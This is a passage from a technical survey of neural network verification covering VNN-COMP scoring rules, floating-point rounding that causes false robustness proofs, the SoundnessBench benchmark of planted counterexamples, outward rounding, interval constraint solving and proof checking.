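In 2025, the VNN-COMP organisers first noticed that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* therefore gives two sets of results, one counting only exact violations and the other also counting counterexamples that miss by up to 10^−6. The "incorrect" columns also include missing counterexamples.

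| Tool | Correct "holds", exact | Correct "holds", tolerance | Incorrect, exact | Incorrect, tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,493 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,370 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,072 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 908 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 810 | 810 | 0 | 0 |
| NNV | 747 | 728 | 0 | 19 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 740 | 55 | 437 |
| Total | 7,554 | 7,121 | 62 | 495 |

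The tolerance changed 433 "holds" verdicts from correct to incorrect. It did not change the number of counterexamples credited to any tool, and the organisers do not explain why. Of the 433 verdicts, 382 came from SobolBox, which does not prove its "holds" verdicts, and 51 came from four tools that try to prove theirs.

Some of those 51 proofs may be correct, because a judge who allows a tolerance can accept a violation of a property that holds. In the small network with c = 2.0000005, the property holds and a verifier can prove it. But the margin at (1, 0) is only 0.0000005, so a judge who allows a tolerance of 10^−6 would accept that input as a violation. The judge must then either penalise a correct proof or count two contradictory answers as correct. A tolerance on the inputs causes the same problem, because the point (1.000001, 0) lies just outside the box and has a negative margin.

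Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026. A counterexample's input must satisfy its limits exactly. The organisers run the input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and check the output. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and refutes any tool's "holds" result. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 10^−4, the counterexample still earns full points, but it goes into a separate class and cannot count against another tool's proof.

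Two contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points. If c = 2.00005, one tool could prove the property and another could return (1, 0) as a counterexample, and each would get 10 points. The improvement is that a counterexample that narrowly fails no longer counts as evidence against a proof.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds, so its result on a borderline input is reproducible but depends on the implementation. The check runs on the CPU of whichever machine the tool's team chose, so the processor can also differ between teams.

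Tools could avoid many of these disputes by searching a little longer. With c = 1.9, the input (1, −1) has a margin of −0.1, and 32-bit rounding cannot change its sign in a network this small. An attack that keeps lowering the margin after it reaches zero needs only a few more steps and returns a counterexample that is more likely to work on other machines. This doesn't help when the smallest margin in the box is close to zero.

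### Proofs that fail on the deployed network

Rounding can also cause false proofs, which are harder to catch than false counterexamples. Murray (*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, 2026) credits Kai Jia and Martin Rinard with first showing in 2021 that rounding in the network can produce false proofs from complete verifiers. Jia and Rinard looked for inputs almost exactly ε from the point where the class changes, so that the slightest error could change the result. Szász and colleagues note that this method works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision.

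Dániel Zombori and colleagues, also in 2021, targeted rounding in the verifier instead. A complete verifier wrongly declared their networks robust because of numerical errors in its mixed-integer solver. Szász and colleagues say that sound verifiers based on bound propagation do not have this weakness.

Their own study concerns the gap between what they call theoretical soundness (correct bounds on the exact network) and practical soundness (correct bounds on the network as it runs). They used networks whose hidden behaviour depends on the computing environment. One classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a GPU, scored 0.11% when processing one image at a time and 98.11% when processing ten at a time.

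None of the eight verifiers, tested in ten configurations on 100 images, was practically sound. All ten configurations missed the behaviour that depended on precision. They also missed the behaviour hidden in the hardest of three networks that depended on the order of operations, although that behaviour never appeared in any of the eight environments tested. Because the networks were sabotaged, the experiment shows that false proofs are possible but not that they are common.

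Murray's experiments give a better idea of the risk for ordinary networks. They used a certifier that accepts an input if its margin exceeds L·ε, where L is the margin's Lipschitz constant. The certifier uses exact fractions, and its developers have proved its code correct, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network.

Murray found false certificates for all three image classifiers tested, but only for changes between about 4·10^−8 and 2·10^−6 in size. At the usual sizes, from 0.141 to 0.3, an attack on the certified test images found none. (These sizes are Euclidean distances.)

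Murray then altered the weights to magnify rounding errors about a millionfold. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images, but the attack now refuted 24 of those certificates. On altered classifiers for clothing and CIFAR-10 images, it refuted 204 (2.5%) and 370 (7.9%) of the certificates, respectively.

Rounding therefore seems a serious risk for people who receive networks from a source they don't trust and a small one for people who train their own. The evidence that the second risk is small is limited, since it comes from a failed attack. Lipschitz certifiers also tend to leave plenty of slack, whereas a complete verifier can prove a property that holds by a tiny margin, which makes it more vulnerable to rounding.

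### Planted counterexamples

Ordinary programming errors can cause false proofs too. *SoundnessBench* reports that in VNN-COMP 2023, Marabou returned "holds" for every property in the vision transformer benchmark. Nobody had a counterexample, but the claim later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. This is a good reason to want more than the absence of a counterexample to support ACT's 200 unchallenged "holds" verdicts on the same benchmark in 2026, though it doesn't show that those verdicts are wrong.

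*SoundnessBench* provides questions with known answers. Its developers trained small networks to misclassify chosen inputs but resist attacks everywhere else. They kept only the planted counterexamples that both AutoAttack and a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each failed to find, which left 206 in 26 networks. The full set also contains ordinary questions, so that verifier developers cannot assume every property is false. In the VNN-COMP 2025 version, however, every question had a counterexample.

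The tests exposed errors in three verifiers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT returned false "holds" verdicts for networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each patch of values with its average. On one such network, both tools got all nine planted questions wrong when they split neurons. Both relied on the auto_LiRPA library, whose code treated the distance between patches as always equal to their size. Its developers have since fixed this. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false "holds" verdicts on 29 of 30 planted questions about three other networks. Marabou's developers suspect the connection to Gurobi, but the cause is unconfirmed.

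Exact arithmetic would not have prevented the pooling error, because rounding did not cause it. The error also makes the usual method of comparing tools with each other less reliable, since two verifiers that share a library can return the same wrong answer. SuperSimple also uses auto_LiRPA.

Errors in counterexamples are much easier to catch than errors in proofs. In 2026, 955 of the 1,135 results that were incorrect or lacked a counterexample came from Agate. Its developer partly blames a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The organisers' check caught these errors without any planted answers.

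### Rounding outwards

A verifier can account for rounding errors in its own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the interval always contains the exact value. PyRAT does this on CPUs. On a GPU it relies on PyTorch, which offers no control over the direction of rounding, so the guarantee does not apply there. PyRAT ran on a machine without a GPU in VNN-COMP 2025 and on one with a GPU in 2026.

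In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot tested PyRAT and α,β-CROWN on a CPU and a GPU, using nine SAT ReLU questions. They turned off the tools' attacks and allowed five minutes per question. PyRAT answered one question on the CPU, correctly, and three on the GPU, two of them wrongly. With its default settings, α,β-CROWN gave two wrong answers on the CPU and one on the GPU.

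Tsao and Talbot blame rounding, although they did not isolate the cause. This is plausible because SAT ReLU is unusually sensitive to rounding. A solution to one of its logic puzzles puts both outputs exactly at the limits of the property, so an error in the last digit can hide the solution. The test is weak evidence about normal use. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made no errors on this benchmark in VNN-COMP 2025, when they ran with attacks and a mixed-integer solver.

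Outward rounding alone doesn't guarantee practical soundness. If a verifier computes 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 in that order, its interval contains only 1, but a 32-bit network that adds 1 to 2^24 before subtracting outputs 0. Szász and colleagues prove that if a system may add numbers in any order, then for some sums, at least one order makes the verifier's result wrong. Sorting the numbers first does not solve this.

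If the deployed system always computes in one known order, a verifier can follow the same order with the same precision and rounding, and its bounds are then valid for that system. *TAO* notes that software for reproducible calculations exists, but that it is slower and takes engineering effort.

Murray's method requires the margin to exceed L·ε + D, where D is an upper limit on how much rounding can change the margin anywhere within distance ε of the input. This avoids tracking each operation through the verifier's bounds. In the small network, 32-bit rounding changes the margin by less than 0.000001. Setting D to 0.000001 doesn't affect the proof when c = 2.5, because the smallest margin is 0.5, but it correctly prevents a proof when c = 2.00000001.

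Murray compared this method with GPUPoly, which rounds outwards on a GPU. The table shows the share of test images that the network classified correctly and that each method could prove robust. The 32-bit columns account for rounding in the network, while the exact columns ignore it. The table includes two versions of EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters.

| Images | Lipschitz, exact | Lipschitz, 32-bit | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
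|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.40% | 95.17% | 97.09% | 90.46% |
| Clothing | 79.54% | 78.47% | 49.43% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 41.26% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 74.46% | 0.00% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 54.54% | 0.00% |

GPUPoly loses nearly all its proofs on four of the five networks because it adds an allowance for rounding to every product, and these allowances grow from layer to layer. Running the analysis itself in 32 bits causes part of the loss. A modified version still proved only 3% on CIFAR-10, even though it runs in 64 bits and undercounts the network's rounding.

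Murray's method loses few proofs except on CIFAR-10, where it loses more than half. Also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the actual errors raises the CIFAR-10 result from 16.96% to 27.52%. Comparing the two tools is less reliable than comparing results within each, because the tools cover different perturbation sets and the networks were trained in a way that suits Lipschitz certification.

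Neither tool loses any proofs for networks that run in 64-bit arithmetic, but neither proves anything for 16-bit networks. This is a serious limitation because large networks often run in 16 bits or fewer. Murray's theory also does not cover merged operations or code written for particular hardware.

Some researchers instead translate the network into C and check it with a general program verifier that handles floating-point arithmetic. According to Murray, a 2025 benchmark by Edoardo Manino and colleagues contains networks translated this way, with up to 170,000 parameters, and the verifiers solve few of its problems.

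### Interval constraint solving

JET, the solver that Tsao and Talbot propose, combines outward rounding with a search that can run on a GPU. It stores every value in the network as an interval and passes limits both forwards and backwards. In the small network with c = 2.5, a counterexample needs h1 + h2 ≥ 2.5, and the method can rule this out as follows:

1. Neither neuron can exceed 2, so each must be at least 0.5.
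2. This requires x1 + x2 ≥ 0.5 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0.5. Since x1 is at most 1, x2 must lie between −0.5 and 0.5.
3. Neither neuron can now exceed 1.5, so each must be at least 1.
4. This forces x2 to be 0, so neither neuron can exceed 1. Their sum is at most 2, which contradicts the requirement.

Forward intervals alone prove the property only for c above 4. Here the backward steps make a split unnecessary, but each round lowers the neurons' upper limit by only c − 2, so a proof for c = 2.01 would take about a hundred rounds.

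When the limits stop improving, JET halves the box and tests the centre of each half on the real network. It does not split boxes narrower than 10^−6, and returns "unknown" if any remain undecided.

JET gave no wrong answers on the nine SAT ReLU questions, but it settled only two, both with counterexamples. Because it never returned "holds", the experiment hardly tested whether its proofs are reliable. Tsao and Talbot think JET is slow partly because it breaks every weighted sum into many three-variable constraints. They also suspect intervals are too imprecise for larger networks.

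### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can make its "holds" verdicts checkable too by recording a proof for a separate program to check. The checker can be much simpler than the verifier, so it is easier to trust.

For the small network with c = 2.5, the proof could consist of the three cases that branch and bound closed, each with its lower bound on the margin. A checker would confirm that the cases cover every activation pattern and that each bound follows from the network's weights and has a positive minimum. If it used exact fractions, neither rounding nor a bug in the verifier could make it accept a false proof.

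*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2026) describes such proofs as extremely large, which limits their use. During a search, a verifier derives many facts that turn out to be unnecessary. The paper's method works out which facts the final contradiction depends on and deletes the rest. The best version made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%, while verification took 7% to 20% longer. This makes proofs more practical, but minimisation cannot produce a short proof of a property that has none.

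Abstraction also requires a proof that the network with merged neurons includes everything the original can do. Without that proof, a result proved about the merged network may not hold for the original. Yizhak Elboher and colleagues addressed this kind of verification in *Abstraction-based proof production in formal verification of neural networks* (2025).

Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs of "holds" verdicts as a long-term goal of VNN-COMP. A checked proof would have exposed the false verdicts that average pooling caused, as long as the checker did not share the faulty code. But it would not detect rounding in the deployed network. For example, the small network with c = 2.00000001 has a valid proof, yet a 32-bit computer still gets a margin of zero at (1, 0). For the proof to cover that computer, it would have to establish a stronger property, such as a margin above 0.000001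 throughout the box.
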